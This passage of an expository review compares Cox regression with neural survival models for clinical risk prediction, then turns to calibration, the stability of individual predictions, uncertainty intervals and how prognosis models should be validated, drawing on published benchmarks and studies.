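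Adding covariates does not necessarily give neural models an advantage. Deng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dolezalova and colleagues, who trained a Cox model and DeepSurv on 608 variables from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Both models ranked people better than an older heart disease score did, but the two models' C-indexes were almost identical.

In the original five studies, the Cox models were better calibrated than the networks for Black men, the smallest group, with 1,354 people and 300 events. Calibration was similar in most other comparisons. But in MESA, all five models greatly overestimated risk. Across the ten risk groups of women, predicted risk reached about 43% and observed risk about 18%. Among men, predicted risk reached about 60% and observed risk about 20%.

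About 8% of MESA participants had a heart attack or stroke during follow-up, compared with 16% of the people in the older studies used for training. Deng and colleagues think that intensive screening in MESA may have led more high-risk participants to take preventive drugs. None of the models had information about this change, so a more flexible formula could not correct for it. Recalibration greatly reduced the error in all five models. However, Deng and colleagues estimated the correction from the same MESA participants they tested it on, so it would probably work somewhat less well on new people.

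## Are neural models more accurate when patients are measured repeatedly?

Repeated measurements should suit neural networks, because a network can learn from the whole course of a patient's creatinine or blood pressure. But when a network is more accurate than a Cox model, it may have made better use of the measurements, or it may have received measurements that the Cox model did not. Researchers can't tell which unless they give both models the same measurements, and in many comparisons they haven't done so.

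### When only the network receives the measurements

In *SurvBench*, Mesinovic and Zhu (2025) tested five models on hospital records from four databases. In the three intensive care databases, the models predicted death in the unit within ten days of admission. Three neural networks, Dynamic-DeepHit, DySurv and TransformerSurv, received vital signs and laboratory results from the first 24 hours, averaged over four-hour periods. Cox regression and DeepHit received only fixed characteristics such as age and sex. In the fourth database, MC-MED, the models predicted whether emergency patients would go on to a ward, an observation unit or intensive care. The table gives Antolini's C-index followed by the integrated Brier score.

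| Model | Repeated measurements? | MIMIC-IV | eICU | HiRID | MC-MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | No | 0.683 / 0.072 | 0.589 / 0.073 | 0.615 / 0.099 | 0.702 / 0.117 |
| DeepHit | No | 0.692 / 0.071 | 0.580 / 0.071 | 0.636 / 0.098 | 0.735 / 0.141 |
| Dynamic-DeepHit | Yes | 0.842 / 0.071 | 0.753 / 0.072 | 0.862 / 0.089 | 0.749 / 0.137 |
| DySurv | Yes | 0.821 / 0.078 | 0.763 / 0.077 | 0.819 / 0.094 | 0.733 / 0.141 |
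| TransformerSurv | Yes | 0.807 / 0.100 | 0.796 / 0.082 | 0.830 / 0.105 | 0.753 / 0.137 |

On HiRID, which comes from a Swiss hospital, the networks that used the measurements scored 0.82 to 0.86, and Cox regression without them scored 0.615. The measurements explain most of this gap, because DeepHit, a neural network that was not given them, did about as badly as Cox regression in all three intensive care databases. Mesinovic and Zhu did not test a landmark Cox model with the latest value of each measurement, which would have needed only 18 more covariates on HiRID.

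The measurements improved the ranking far more than the Brier score. On MIMIC-IV, Dynamic-DeepHit's C-index was 0.16 higher than Cox regression's, but their Brier scores were almost equal. One reason is that measurements from the first day become less informative as time passes. Mesinovic and Zhu also report a time-dependent AUC, the share of pairs ranked correctly when one patient has died by a given time and the other is still alive. Dynamic-DeepHit's AUC fell from 0.841 after three days to 0.732 after seven, while Cox regression's fell from 0.687 to 0.671. The Brier score averages over the whole follow-up, including the later days when the network's advantage was small.

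The way Mesinovic and Zhu trained the networks also affected the probabilities. TransformerSurv had the worst Brier score in all three intensive care databases. Its loss gave ranking three times as much weight as the likelihood, while Dynamic-DeepHit's gave ranking a tenth as much weight as the likelihood. In a pilot run on eICU, DySurv's loss counted each death up to 20 times because deaths were rare. Removing the extra weight on deaths reduced DySurv's integrated Brier score from 0.34 to 0.10 and changed the C-index by less than half a percentage point.

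On the emergency department task, Cox regression had the worst C-index but the best integrated Brier score. Even TransformerSurv with added diagnosis codes and radiology reports scored 0.128, compared with 0.117 for Cox regression (lower is better). Part of this difference may come from the scoring method. Mesinovic and Zhu scored each type of admission by treating the other types as censoring. They fitted the Cox models the same way, but the networks estimated the probability of each type while accounting for the others.

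The networks still ranked patients well by risk in a different hospital. After training on eICU, which covers 335 American hospitals, TransformerSurv had a C-index of 0.812 and Dynamic-DeepHit 0.800 on patients in MIMIC-IV, which comes from a Boston hospital. Their integrated Brier scores were between 0.07 and 0.08. Cox regression had a C-index of only about 0.57, but its only predictors were age and sex.

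### When every model receives the same measurements

De Swart and colleagues separated the choice of how to summarise a patient's history from the choice of how to turn that summary into a risk. Most studies make both choices together. They summarised the history using the first visit, the latest visit, a recurrent network, or functional principal components, which describe a marker's course as a mixture of a few typical curves. They then predicted the event with Cox regression, a random survival forest or, for the recurrent network, a second neural network.

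They first tested these combinations on simulated patients with up to 21 visits each. In the simplest simulation, every patient's marker changed at the same speed $b$ from a different starting level $a_i$. The hazard was then

$$h_0(t)\exp\bigl(\beta(a_i+bt)\bigr)=\bigl[h_0(t)e^{\beta bt}\bigr]\exp(\beta a_i).$$

The trend is the same for every patient, so it becomes part of the baseline hazard. A Cox model that used only the first visit was almost perfect, and later visits could add little except a more precise estimate of $a_i$.

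Repeated measurements helped when the slopes differed between patients. Using the latest visit instead of the first reduced the error considerably. The recurrent network reduced it further, especially at later landmarks, where it had more visits to estimate each patient's slope. A joint model with a straight line for each patient would have matched the way the data were simulated, but de Swart and colleagues did not include one.

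The recurrent network had its clearest advantage when a fourth marker affected the hazard only after about three years. This marker took a new random value at every visit, and each value eventually changed the hazard permanently, multiplying it by up to six or dividing it by up to nine. The latest visit contained no information about the earlier values that were about to take effect. Only the recurrent network trained to predict both the event and the next measurements appeared to capture the delayed effect. An analyst could add a delayed running total of the marker to a Cox model, but would first have to suspect the delay.

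In the Alzheimer's study, de Swart and colleagues predicted dementia from real patients' brain scans and tests of memory and thinking. A random survival forest that used only the latest visit, the simplest summary of a patient's measurements, performed best, with an average time-dependent AUC of 0.96 and a Brier score of 0.07. The best versions of Cox regression and the recurrent network came close. Training the recurrent network on the event as well as the measurements had helped in the simulations but made it worse here. Trying 100 random combinations of settings improved the network, but it still did not outperform the forest.

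These people had fewer visits than the simulated patients, and most had censored follow-up, so there was little data for learning complicated patterns. The history may also have added little to the latest test scores, because doctors use similar tests to diagnose dementia. The separate Cox models that de Swart and colleagues trained for each landmark often did poorly. They had more than 20 covariates and no penalty, so penalised versions might have done better.

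### How strong can a Cox model with a patient's history be?

Signorelli and Retif (2024), in *An empirical appraisal of methods for the dynamic prediction of survival*, tested such a penalised version but included no neural network. Their strongest method first fits a straight line to each marker up to the landmark, using information from other patients to stabilise the lines of those with few visits. A Cox model with a ridge penalty then uses each patient's estimated levels and slopes as covariates. They applied it to the same Alzheimer's study, to ROSMAP, a study of ageing and dementia, and to a trial of 312 patients with a liver disease. The table gives the C-index at the first and last landmarks.

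| Method | Alzheimer's study, years 2 and 4 | ROSMAP, years 2 and 6 | Liver disease, years 2.5 and 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, first visit | 0.901, 0.856 | 0.824, 0.786 | 0.813, 0.788 |
| Cox, latest values | 0.906, 0.855 | 0.844, 0.860 | 0.798, 0.796 |
| Penalised Cox, levels and slopes | 0.913, 0.904 | 0.846, 0.868 | 0.826, 0.821 |
| Random survival forest, levels and slopes | 0.891, 0.871 | Failed, 0.853 | 0.796, 0.782 |

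In ROSMAP, the first visit became less useful over time while the updated models kept improving. In the Alzheimer's study, the latest values gave no advantage over the first visit at year four, but the penalised model scored almost 0.05 higher than either. The penalty, rather than the slopes, may explain much of this gap, since the model with the latest values had 26 covariates, no penalty and fewer people left to learn from. Testing a penalised Cox model with the latest values would have settled the question, but Signorelli and Retif did not do so. The differences in Brier score were generally smaller, though the penalised model was usually among the best on that measure too.

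Signorelli and Retif found that Cox regression beat random survival forests when both used the same type of summary, but de Swart and colleagues found that the forest did best. The two groups selected different people from the Alzheimer's study and used different settings, so it is still unclear which method is better, even for this one disease. A neural network for repeated measurements should at least have to beat the penalised Cox model, which took less than two minutes to fit on the largest of the three datasets.

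An older comparison did include a neural network. *Multivariate longitudinal data for survival analysis of cardiovascular event prediction* (Nguyen, Vasconcellos and colleagues, 2023) followed 3,539 American adults who had attended six examinations over 15 years. Its models used 35 variables to predict heart disease and strokes over the next 17 years.

| Model | Information used | C-index |
|---|---|---|
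| Random survival forest | Statistics computed from all six examinations | 0.778 |
| Dynamic-DeepHit | All six examinations | 0.767 |
| Random survival forest | All six examinations, each value a separate covariate | 0.766 |
| Cox regression | Latest examination | 0.75 |
| Penalised Cox regression | Statistics computed from all six examinations | 0.713 |
| Cox regression | First examination | 0.709 |

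Dynamic-DeepHit ranked people slightly better than a Cox model that used the latest values, but no better than a forest that ignored the order of the examinations. With only 181 events, the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The penalised Cox model did badly with the roughly 250 computed statistics. Nguyen and colleagues could not fit a joint model to all 32 repeatedly measured variables. They could fit one to nine standard risk factors, but it predicted less accurately than the other methods.

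### Patients who leave hospital before the event

A Cox model can also perform worse in a fair comparison because the analyst uses it to answer the wrong question. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, predicted whether hospital patients with a catheter in a large vein would develop a bloodstream infection within seven days. They used records of 30,862 catheter episodes at a Belgian hospital and updated the predictions daily for up to 30 days. All the models were regressions with the same 21 predictors.

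Only 1.3% of the catheter episodes led to an infection in the first week, because most patients went home, died or had the catheter removed first. An ordinary Cox model treats these competing events as censoring, so it overstates the risk of infection. At the start of the catheter episode, it predicted about 1.7 times as many infections as occurred. The models that accounted for competing risks predicted within about 5% of the actual number.

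The ordinary Cox model also ranked patients less well, with an AUC of 0.656 compared with 0.721 for the best model. Suppose two patients have the same daily infection hazard of 0.3%, but one will go home after two days and the other will stay all week. Their risks are about 0.6% and 2.1%, yet the Cox model gives both 2.1% because it doesn't account for discharge. A model that does can learn which patients are likely to leave early.

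When Gao and colleagues updated the predictors each day, the Cox landmark supermodel had the lowest AUC for the first week of updates and never exceeded 0.731, while the other supermodels peaked at 0.741 to 0.747 on day five. Adding two earlier values of each predictor and the changes between days did not improve the predictions.

Analysts can fix this problem with Cox regression, without a neural network. The model with the AUC of 0.721 calculates risk by combining the hazards from several Cox models, one for infection and one for each competing event. Logistic regression also worked well because it counts patients who went home without an infection as uninfected. This is possible only because the hospital knew how every stay ended, so there was no real censoring. Gao and colleagues report that random forests did better than the regressions in a companion study, but they did not test a neural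 network.

The intensive care results in SurvBench have a similar weakness, which affects both the networks and Cox regression. Mesinovic and Zhu treated patients who left intensive care alive as censored. Their Kaplan–Meier curve for MIMIC-IV falls to about 0.82 by day ten, an apparent 18% risk of death, although only 5.7% of patients died in the unit within that time. A model that matched this curve would have a good Brier score in the benchmark but would greatly overstate a new patient's risk of dying in the unit.

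### Transformers trained on health records

The largest studies use whole medical records instead of a chosen set of markers. Most cardiovascular risk tools still use a single value of each predictor from the start of follow-up, as Kuo, Welberry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic prediction of cardiovascular risk from linked primary care records*, their plan for an Australian study. One partial exception is QRISK3, a British score based on Cox regression, which includes how much a patient's blood pressure readings vary, according to the list of predictors in *Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction*.

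TRisk is a transformer, a type of neural network that learns which entries in a sequence are relevant to one another. It takes as input the sequence of a patient's recorded diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures, with the patient's age at each entry. In *Refined selection of individuals for preventive cardiovascular disease treatment*, Rao, Li and colleagues developed a version that predicts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using records of 3 million English adults. They estimated that it could reduce the number of people eligible for preventive treatment by about a third while preventing at least as many events as current approaches. This estimate is a projection from past records, and the benefit to patients has yet to be tested in practice.

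In a later study, *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) applied TRisk to patients who already had heart failure. They trained it on 304,152 patients and tested it on 99,382 from other English general practices. For death within three years, TRisk had a C-index of 0.845, compared with 0.728 for a Cox model based on an established heart failure score. Both models were well calibrated overall. If doctors had acted on predicted risks above 50%, TRisk would have given 7,693 fewer false alarms than the Cox model and missed 2,383 fewer deaths. At a 25% threshold, however, TRisk would have missed more deaths than the Cox model.

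The gain of 0.117 in the C-index is far larger than any in the comparisons with equal inputs, but here the inputs were very unequal. TRisk could use more than 4,000 codes, while the Cox model had a short list of predictors. The Cox model also lacked two important predictors, because the records contained no usable measurement of how well the heart pumps and no grade of symptom severity for 96.6% of patients. Adding further predictors to the Cox model barely helped.

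A random survival forest that used TRisk's codes reached only 0.754, so the codes alone do not explain the gain. Much of it probably comes from the order and timing of the entries, or from how the transformer combines them. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the model's contribution from the data's. They did not test a penalised Cox model with the same codes and simple summaries of their timing, such as the years since each diagnosis.

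The way Rao and colleagues chose prediction dates makes TRisk's calibration harder to trust. For each patient, they picked a random day between the diagnosis of heart failure and the end of follow-up, which for many patients was death. This causes the same mismatch as random landmarking. Patients who died soon after diagnosis could only receive an early date, so they are overrepresented among the early predictions, and TRisk probably overestimates the risk of patients whom a doctor sees in the first months. A calibration plot could not reveal this error, because Rao and colleagues chose the test patients' dates in the same way.

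Rao and colleagues also tested TRisk on 21,767 American patients with heart failure from MIMIC-IV. The best of three versions had a C-index of 0.802 and was better calibrated than the other two. But they first trained the British model further on 40% of the American patients, so this was not an external validation of the finished model. Combining British and local training improved the C-index by about 0.04. A hospital that wanted similar accuracy would therefore probably need several thousand local patients with known outcomes. The American test did not include a Cox model, so it provides no evidence on whether TRisk's advantage over Cox regression holds in another country.

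## How far can a risk estimate be trusted for one patient?

The comparisons so far average over hundreds or thousands of patients, but the woman with kidney disease wants to know whether her own five-year risk of death is really 20%. Her outcome will not settle this, because she could either survive or die if her risk were 20%. Doctors can only check the estimate by counting how many similar patients die, so the answer depends on which patients they treat as similar.

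### Calibrated for whom?

Suppose a model predicts five-year risk from age and creatinine, and a clinic follows 400 patients for the full five years.

| Patients (100 in each row) | Predicted risk | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, low creatinine | 10% | 10 |
| Younger, high creatinine | 20% | 30 |
| Older, low creatinine | 20% | 10 |
| Older, high creatinine | 30% | 30 |

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to match the overall event rate, and here both are 20%. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions are, on average, neither too extreme nor too moderate. Moderate calibration requires the right event rate among all patients who receive the same prediction. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* writes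 this as

$$P(Y=1\mid S=r)=r,$$

where $S$ is the predicted risk and $Y=1$ means that the event happens. The model in the table meets this condition too. Of the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 40 die.

Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be correct for every combination of covariates. The model does not meet this standard here. It relies on age, which has no effect on risk in this clinic, and predicts a 20% risk both for younger patients with high creatinine, whose risk is 30%, and for older patients with low creatinine, whose risk is 10%. A calibration plot would look perfect because the two errors cancel. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* also distinguishes the risk among people with the same covariates from the risk among people with the same prediction.

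Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration "utopic" and advise against aiming for it. Even moderate calibration takes a lot of data to check. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it.

Even strong calibration would not give a patient a risk unique to her. Suppose half of the younger patients with high creatinine have diabetes, and their risk is 50% with diabetes and 10% without it. A woman in this group who has diabetes has a risk of 20% among patients with the same prediction, 30% among those with the same age and creatinine, and 50% among those who also have diabetes. Her risk depends on which patients she is grouped with, which is known as the reference class problem. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that truly individual risks do not exist, because a different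 set of covariates puts the patient in a different group.

Two models with different covariates can give the same patient different risk estimates and both be correct, because each estimate describes the group of patients who share that patient's values for the model's covariates. If the models use the same covariates, both estimates describe the same group, so at least one must be wrong.

### What no method can guarantee

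A confidence interval for a patient's risk would be most useful if it were valid whatever the true relationship between covariates and risk. Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that any such interval has a minimum length.

The reason is easiest to see when no two patients in a study have exactly the same covariates. In one hypothetical world, every patient has a risk of 20%. In another, one in five covariate patterns means certain death and the rest mean certain survival, with no regularity in which patterns are deadly. Both worlds produce the same kind of data, in which about 20% of patients die and no pattern occurs twice. An interval that works in the first world must include 20%. To be right for 90% of patients in the second, it must also include 0% for most of them, so it cannot shrink to a point however many patients the study has.

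Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out when shorter intervals are possible. With continuous covariates, such as an exact creatinine level, the length never shrinks to zero. It can shrink to zero with a limited number of covariate patterns, but only if the effective number is smaller than the square of the number of patients. Twenty yes-or-no covariates give 1,048,576 patterns, so if all patterns were equally common, a study of 1,000 patients would be close to the limit of 1,000,000.

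Practical methods avoid this limit by making assumptions. Cox regression assumes a formula, and most neural networks effectively assume that patients with creatinine levels of 1.50 and 1.51 mg/dl have similar risks. The second assumption is usually reasonable, but each method's intervals are valid only if its assumptions hold.

### Similar accuracy, different risks

In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020), Li, Sperrin and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters for individual patients. They used the records of 3.6 million patients from 391 English general practices to predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with 19 methods. All had a C-index of about 0.87. They then selected the patients to whom the Cox-based score QRISK3 gave a risk of about 10%. National guidelines recommend considering a statin at that level, according to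 *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*.

| Model | Predicted ten-year risk for these patients |
|---|---|
| QRISK3 | 9.5–10.5% |
| Random forest | 2.9–9.2% |
| Neural network | 2.4–7.2% |
| Logistic regression | 2.2–5.8% |

The neural network would have put all these patients below the treatment threshold. It made yes-or-no predictions and counted censored patients as free of disease, which makes risks too low. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, also counted them this way and gave even lower risks. The network's low estimates therefore do not show that neural survival models underestimate risk.

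Ignoring censoring does not fully explain the disagreement between models. The network's highest prediction for these patients was three times its lowest, but the predictions would have stayed close together if ignoring censoring had lowered every risk by the same factor. When Li and colleagues excluded censored patients, the risks changed but varied just as much between models. Of the 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above the 7.5% treatment threshold, 57.8% would fall below it with another model.

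Later work avoided censoring by studying diagnosis. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, predicted which of 6,087 patients with leg symptoms had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can be fatal if it travels to the lungs. Logistic regression and a neural network used the same six covariates and ranked patients equally well, with an AUC of 0.84. At a risk threshold of 2%, regression would have missed about 2% of the clots and the network 18%, though the network would also have raised far fewer false alarms.

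In the study by Yusufujiang and colleagues, about 5% of the patients whose risk the network put below 2% had a clot, so its lowest estimates must have been too low, although the paper describes both models as well calibrated. An error of a few percentage points is hard to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%, but it matters when the threshold is 2%. Two kinds of regression also gave one patient different risks, 1.1% with ordinary logistic regression and 2.8% with a ridge penalty.

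Barreñada and colleagues varied more of the choices behind a model, including the statistical method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the training data. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant. With 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of a patient's predictions spanned an average of 39 percentage points, compared with 4 points when only the sample varied. The models still ranked patients very well, with an average AUC above 0.9. None was a neural network, so regression and tree-based methods alone can produce this much variation.

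Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should check how consistent a model's individual predictions are before doctors use it. Barreñada and colleagues accept that two equally useful models may recommend different treatments for the same patient, but argue that benefit across the population justifies using either. That is a reasonable argument for a treatment policy, but it does not justify telling a patient that her risk is exactly 10%.

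### Refitting the model

A hospital normally has one dataset and one model, so it cannot tell how a patient's risk estimate would differ if the model had been built from another sample of patients. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2022) recommend imitating new samples with the bootstrap. The computer draws patients at random from the original data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. The analyst repeats every step of model building on the new data, including the choice of covariates and settings, then uses the resulting model to predict the risk of each original patient. Riley and Collins suggest repeating this whole process at least 200 times.

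An instability plot puts each patient's original prediction on the horizontal axis and the refitted models' predictions on the vertical axis. If the model is stable, the points form a narrow band around the diagonal. Riley and Collins used this plot to examine predictions of death within 30 days of a heart attack, with data from the GUSTO-I trial. With all 40,830 patients, the refitted logistic regressions differed from the original by an average of 0.3 percentage points. With 300 patients and 21 deaths, the average difference was 3.2 points, and the refitted predictions for a patient with an original prediction of 50% ranged from 10 to 80%.

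The average difference also depended on the method. With 752 patients and 53 deaths, it was 1.9 points for a lasso regression and 4.4 points for a random forest. Recalibrating the forest on patients held back from training increased the difference to 6.7 points, because training and recalibration each had only part of the data.

Stable predictions can still be wrong. A model that gives every patient the average risk hardly changes between samples, and a Cox model that leaves out a strong interaction may make the same error in every sample. The bootstrap measures how much the estimate depends on the sample, but it cannot detect an error that all the refitted models share.

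### Regression and neural networks at the same sample size

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume compared regression and networks on equally large simulated datasets. They trained each model 100 times and measured the width of the range containing the middle 95% of each patient's predictions. The table gives the average width in percentage points for patients with a true risk of 40 to 50%.

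| Model | Numbers to estimate | 500 patients, new sample each time | 5,000 patients, new sample each time | Same 500 patients, new random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Logistic regression with squares and products | 21 | 41 | 13 | 0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 281 | 39 | 13 | 11 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 33,841 | 49 | 15 | 14 |

The larger network's predictions varied almost twice as much as those of simple logistic regression, although the models' overall accuracy was similar. But logistic regression with squares and products of the predictors was about as unstable as the smaller network. Much of the instability therefore comes from flexibility, and a Cox model with many splines and interactions would probably be similarly unstable. The simulation also favoured simple regression, because the true risks followed a logistic formula.

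Miller and Blume's figures suggest that random seeds cause much less variation than drawing a new sample, although the paper calls the two comparable. For the larger network, the range was 14 points from seeds alone and 49 points for new samples. Since variances add up but ranges do not, seeds would account for only about 8% of the total variance (14²/49²).

In the GUSTO-I data, the networks' predictions also varied more than the regression predictions, mostly for high-risk patients. These patients' risks were so far above the 7% threshold that the decision often stayed the same. All these outcomes were yes or no. In survival data, censoring would probably make individual risks less stable for both Cox models and neural survival models, because they would have fewer observed events to learn from.

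An uncertain prediction can thus have several causes, and more data reduces only some of them.

| Source of uncertainty | How to reveal it | Does more data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited data | Refit on bootstrap samples | Yes |
| Random seed | Retrain on the same data | Not reliably |
| Choice of model, measurements and hospital | Compare reasonable alternatives | Only slightly |
| Chance in the patient's own outcome | Cannot be separated for one patient | No |

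### Intervals, ensembles and Bayesian networks

The refitted models also provide an uncertainty interval. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a heart attack patient whose estimated risk of death was 24%. The model was built from only 500 patients, and the 95% interval ran from about 8% to 58%. The bootstrap also works for survival models. But the interval describes the range of estimates that this way of building a model would produce, so it can miss the true risk if the model is poorly calibrated.

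An ensemble averages the predictions of many models, so chance differences between samples and random seeds partly cancel. Using the average instead of one model's estimate can change a decision. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man wanted a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was at least 5%. The original model gave 5.1%, and the average of the bootstrap models gave 4.7%.

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, train a single network to behave more like an ensemble. They train 200 networks on bootstrap samples, then penalise the final network for departing from their predictions. In the GUSTO-I data, this reduced the average distance between the single network's predictions and the bootstrap networks' median from 5.9 to 1.9 percentage points, with no substantial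 loss of discrimination. The full ensemble came even closer, partly because it averages the same networks, and their average is usually close to their median. Neither method guarantees calibration, and if all the networks underestimate a patient's risk, so will their average. Matijevic and Yau tested only yes-or-no outcomes and left survival times to later work.

A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a range of plausible values instead of a single one. Before training, the analyst chooses a prior, a distribution of plausible values for the weights, which the data then narrow. Each plausible set of weights gives the patient a different risk, and the spread of these risks forms an interval. With censored data, the network can use the usual survival likelihood, which normally assumes that censoring is independent of survival time given the covariates. The interval refers to patients with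 exactly these covariates, but its stated probability is right only if the model and prior are right. For large networks, the calculation is also approximate, which can make the intervals too narrow.

### Conformal prediction with censored patients

Conformal prediction adjusts a model's predictions using patients held back from training. Suppose a model gives each patient a survival time she should exceed with 90% probability. If 15% of the held-back patients die before their predicted time, the method moves the predicted times earlier until only about 10% do. A new patient from the same population will then outlive her predicted time with at least 90% probability, even if the model is poor.

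Censoring makes this harder because it hides whether some of the held-back patients outlived their predicted times. One solution is to keep only patients whose follow-up could have lasted until a fixed time, and to give more weight to those whose covariates made such long follow-up unlikely. This requires censoring to be independent of survival time given the covariates. The analyst must also know how long follow-up could have lasted for patients who died, which is possible when, for example, a study closes on a fixed date. If the analyst has to estimate the weights, the 90% is only approximate.

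The 90% is also an average over patients. It could be 98% among the four-fifths of patients at low risk and 58% among the fifth at high risk. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* applies the idea to whole survival curves and aims for D-calibration, which has the same limitation.

A guarantee about the time of death does not ensure that a risk estimate is accurate. Barber points out that making sure a prediction includes the true outcome is not a meaningful goal when the outcome is yes or no and partly random. If a patient has a 20% risk of dying within five years, a prediction that must be right 90% of the time has to include both "alive" and "dead", which gives her no information.

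### Isotonic survival regression

*Isotonic Survival Regression* aims to get the probabilities themselves right. It takes the risk scores from a deep Cox model such as DeepSurv and replaces the survival curves without reversing the patients' order. If four equally large groups, ordered from low to high predicted risk, have observed five-year survival of 90%, 70%, 80% and 40%, the second and third are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression replaces both values with their average, 75%. The full method makes survival fall with both time and predicted risk.

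To include censored patients, the method first gives each patient in a separate calibration group a provisional survival value. Suppose the original model predicts 80% survival at one year, but half of the patients leave before anyone can see whether they survive the year. In a version with a single time step, the values are:

| What happened | Provisional value |
|---|---|
| Left early | 0.8 |
| Seen alive at one year | 0.8 + 0.2/0.5 = 1.2 |
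| Seen to die | 0.8 − 0.8/0.5 = −0.8 |

Although the individual values make no sense as probabilities, their average does. If true survival is only 70%, the patients with known outcomes average 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.6. Those who left early average 0.8, so the overall average is 0.7, which is correct even though the model predicted 0.8. Statisticians call this double robustness because the average would also be right if the model's survival prediction were correct but its censoring probability wrong.

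The guarantees assume independent censoring given the covariates and hold only as the number of patients grows very large. The strongest guarantee, that the curves approach the true curve for every covariate pattern, has two further conditions. Either the survival model or the censoring model must approach the truth, and patients with higher risk scores must never have better survival at any time, so the survival curves of patients with different scores cannot cross. If this ordering assumption fails, the curves can still be calibrated, but only on average among patients whom the model does not distinguish. In small studies, setting aside a calibration group may make individual predictions less stable, as it did for Riley and Collins's random forest.

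### Do the guarantees survive the next visit?

Most of these guarantees do not automatically hold when the woman with kidney disease returns after three years with a new creatinine value. A conformal guarantee requires that she resemble the patients in the calibration group. Those patients were at their first visit, and some died before year three, whereas she has survived those three years. Isotonic regression has the same problem.

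Recalibrating at each landmark, using only patients still under observation, can restore the guarantee for that landmark. This requires censoring to be independent given everything known by then. Repeated measurements can make this more plausible, because they may record the deterioration that leads a patient to stop coming. But the calibration group shrinks at each later landmark, as the training data did in the Alzheimer's study. Pooling all visits would give more data but count a patient with ten visits ten times. The method could then reach 90% overall because it made many easy predictions for stable patients, with most of its failures at the last visits before death.

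A Bayesian joint model is the exception in principle, because it updates the whole distribution of possible risks with each new measurement. Its intervals remain valid at every visit if the model correctly describes the marker's course, the hazard, and the reasons for visits and censoring. In the prostate cancer simulations, the results depended heavily on modelling the marker's course correctly.

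If a patient's estimated risk rises from 20% to 26% between visits, her doctor needs to know whether the change is larger than the model's uncertainty. Models refitted to bootstrap samples can help if each one predicts her risk at both visits, because errors that affect both predictions equally cancel in the difference. But if the hospital has retrained its neural network between visits, the estimate may change even if her measurements have not.

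## How should a prognosis model be validated and monitored?

A hospital should define the risk it wants to predict before it tests any model. For the woman with kidney disease, this might be the risk that an adult with chronic kidney disease will die within five years of any clinic visit with a new creatinine result, if doctors keep treating such patients as they do now. The definition should include the treatment policy because recorded outcomes reflect the treatment patients received. If most high-risk patients in the training data took a protective drug, the predicted risks will be too low for similar patients who don't take it.

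Researchers often don't specify a time horizon for their predictions. Gao and colleagues cite a review of 16 models for catheter infections, 15 of which predicted infection at any time during the hospital stay. Such a risk depends on how long the patient will stay, which nobody knows in advance. Gao and colleagues chose a seven-day horizon because clinicians considered that a useful period in which to act.

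### Compare models on equal terms

The next step is to compare the candidate model with a well-built Cox model that receives the same information. For patients measured once, the Cox model should include splines, plausible interactions and a penalty. For patients measured repeatedly, it should be a penalised landmark model that uses each marker's latest value and slope. *Software Application Profile* describes dynamicLM, which supports such comparisons by fitting landmark supermodels with competing risks.

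All of a patient's records should be in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a flexible model can learn a patient's outcome from her early visits and appear to predict it at a later one. A simple solution, described in *Dynamically predicting renal failure after development of diabetes across biobanks*, is to divide the patients once and keep that division at every landmark. Gao and colleagues divided their data by hospital admission, so a patient admitted twice could still have appeared in both the training and test data. They did learn how to fill in missing values from the training data alone, which prevented the test data from influencing that step.

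The analyst should then tune every model on a score that measures how accurate its predicted probabilities are, such as the integrated Brier score, because in the benchmark by Dening and colleagues, tuning for how well the models ranked patients by risk made most networks' probabilities worse.

### Report more than the C-index

Lillelund and colleagues argue that researchers should choose a performance measure to suit the model's purpose. The C-index suits a hospital choosing the ten highest-risk patients for a programme, but not a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 20% and so needs accurate probabilities. To evaluate probabilities, they recommend proper scoring rules, which on average give the best score to a model that predicts the true probabilities. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule if the analyst handles censoring correctly. *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) explains that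 the C-index is not, even in versions that use the predicted risk at a fixed time or the whole survival curve.

Lillelund and colleagues also say that the measure should make the same assumptions about censoring as the model. If patients with severe disease leave a study earlier, the weights in the Brier score should depend on severity. An analyst can estimate these weights with a Cox model for the time of leaving, but standard software usually ignores covariates when estimating them.

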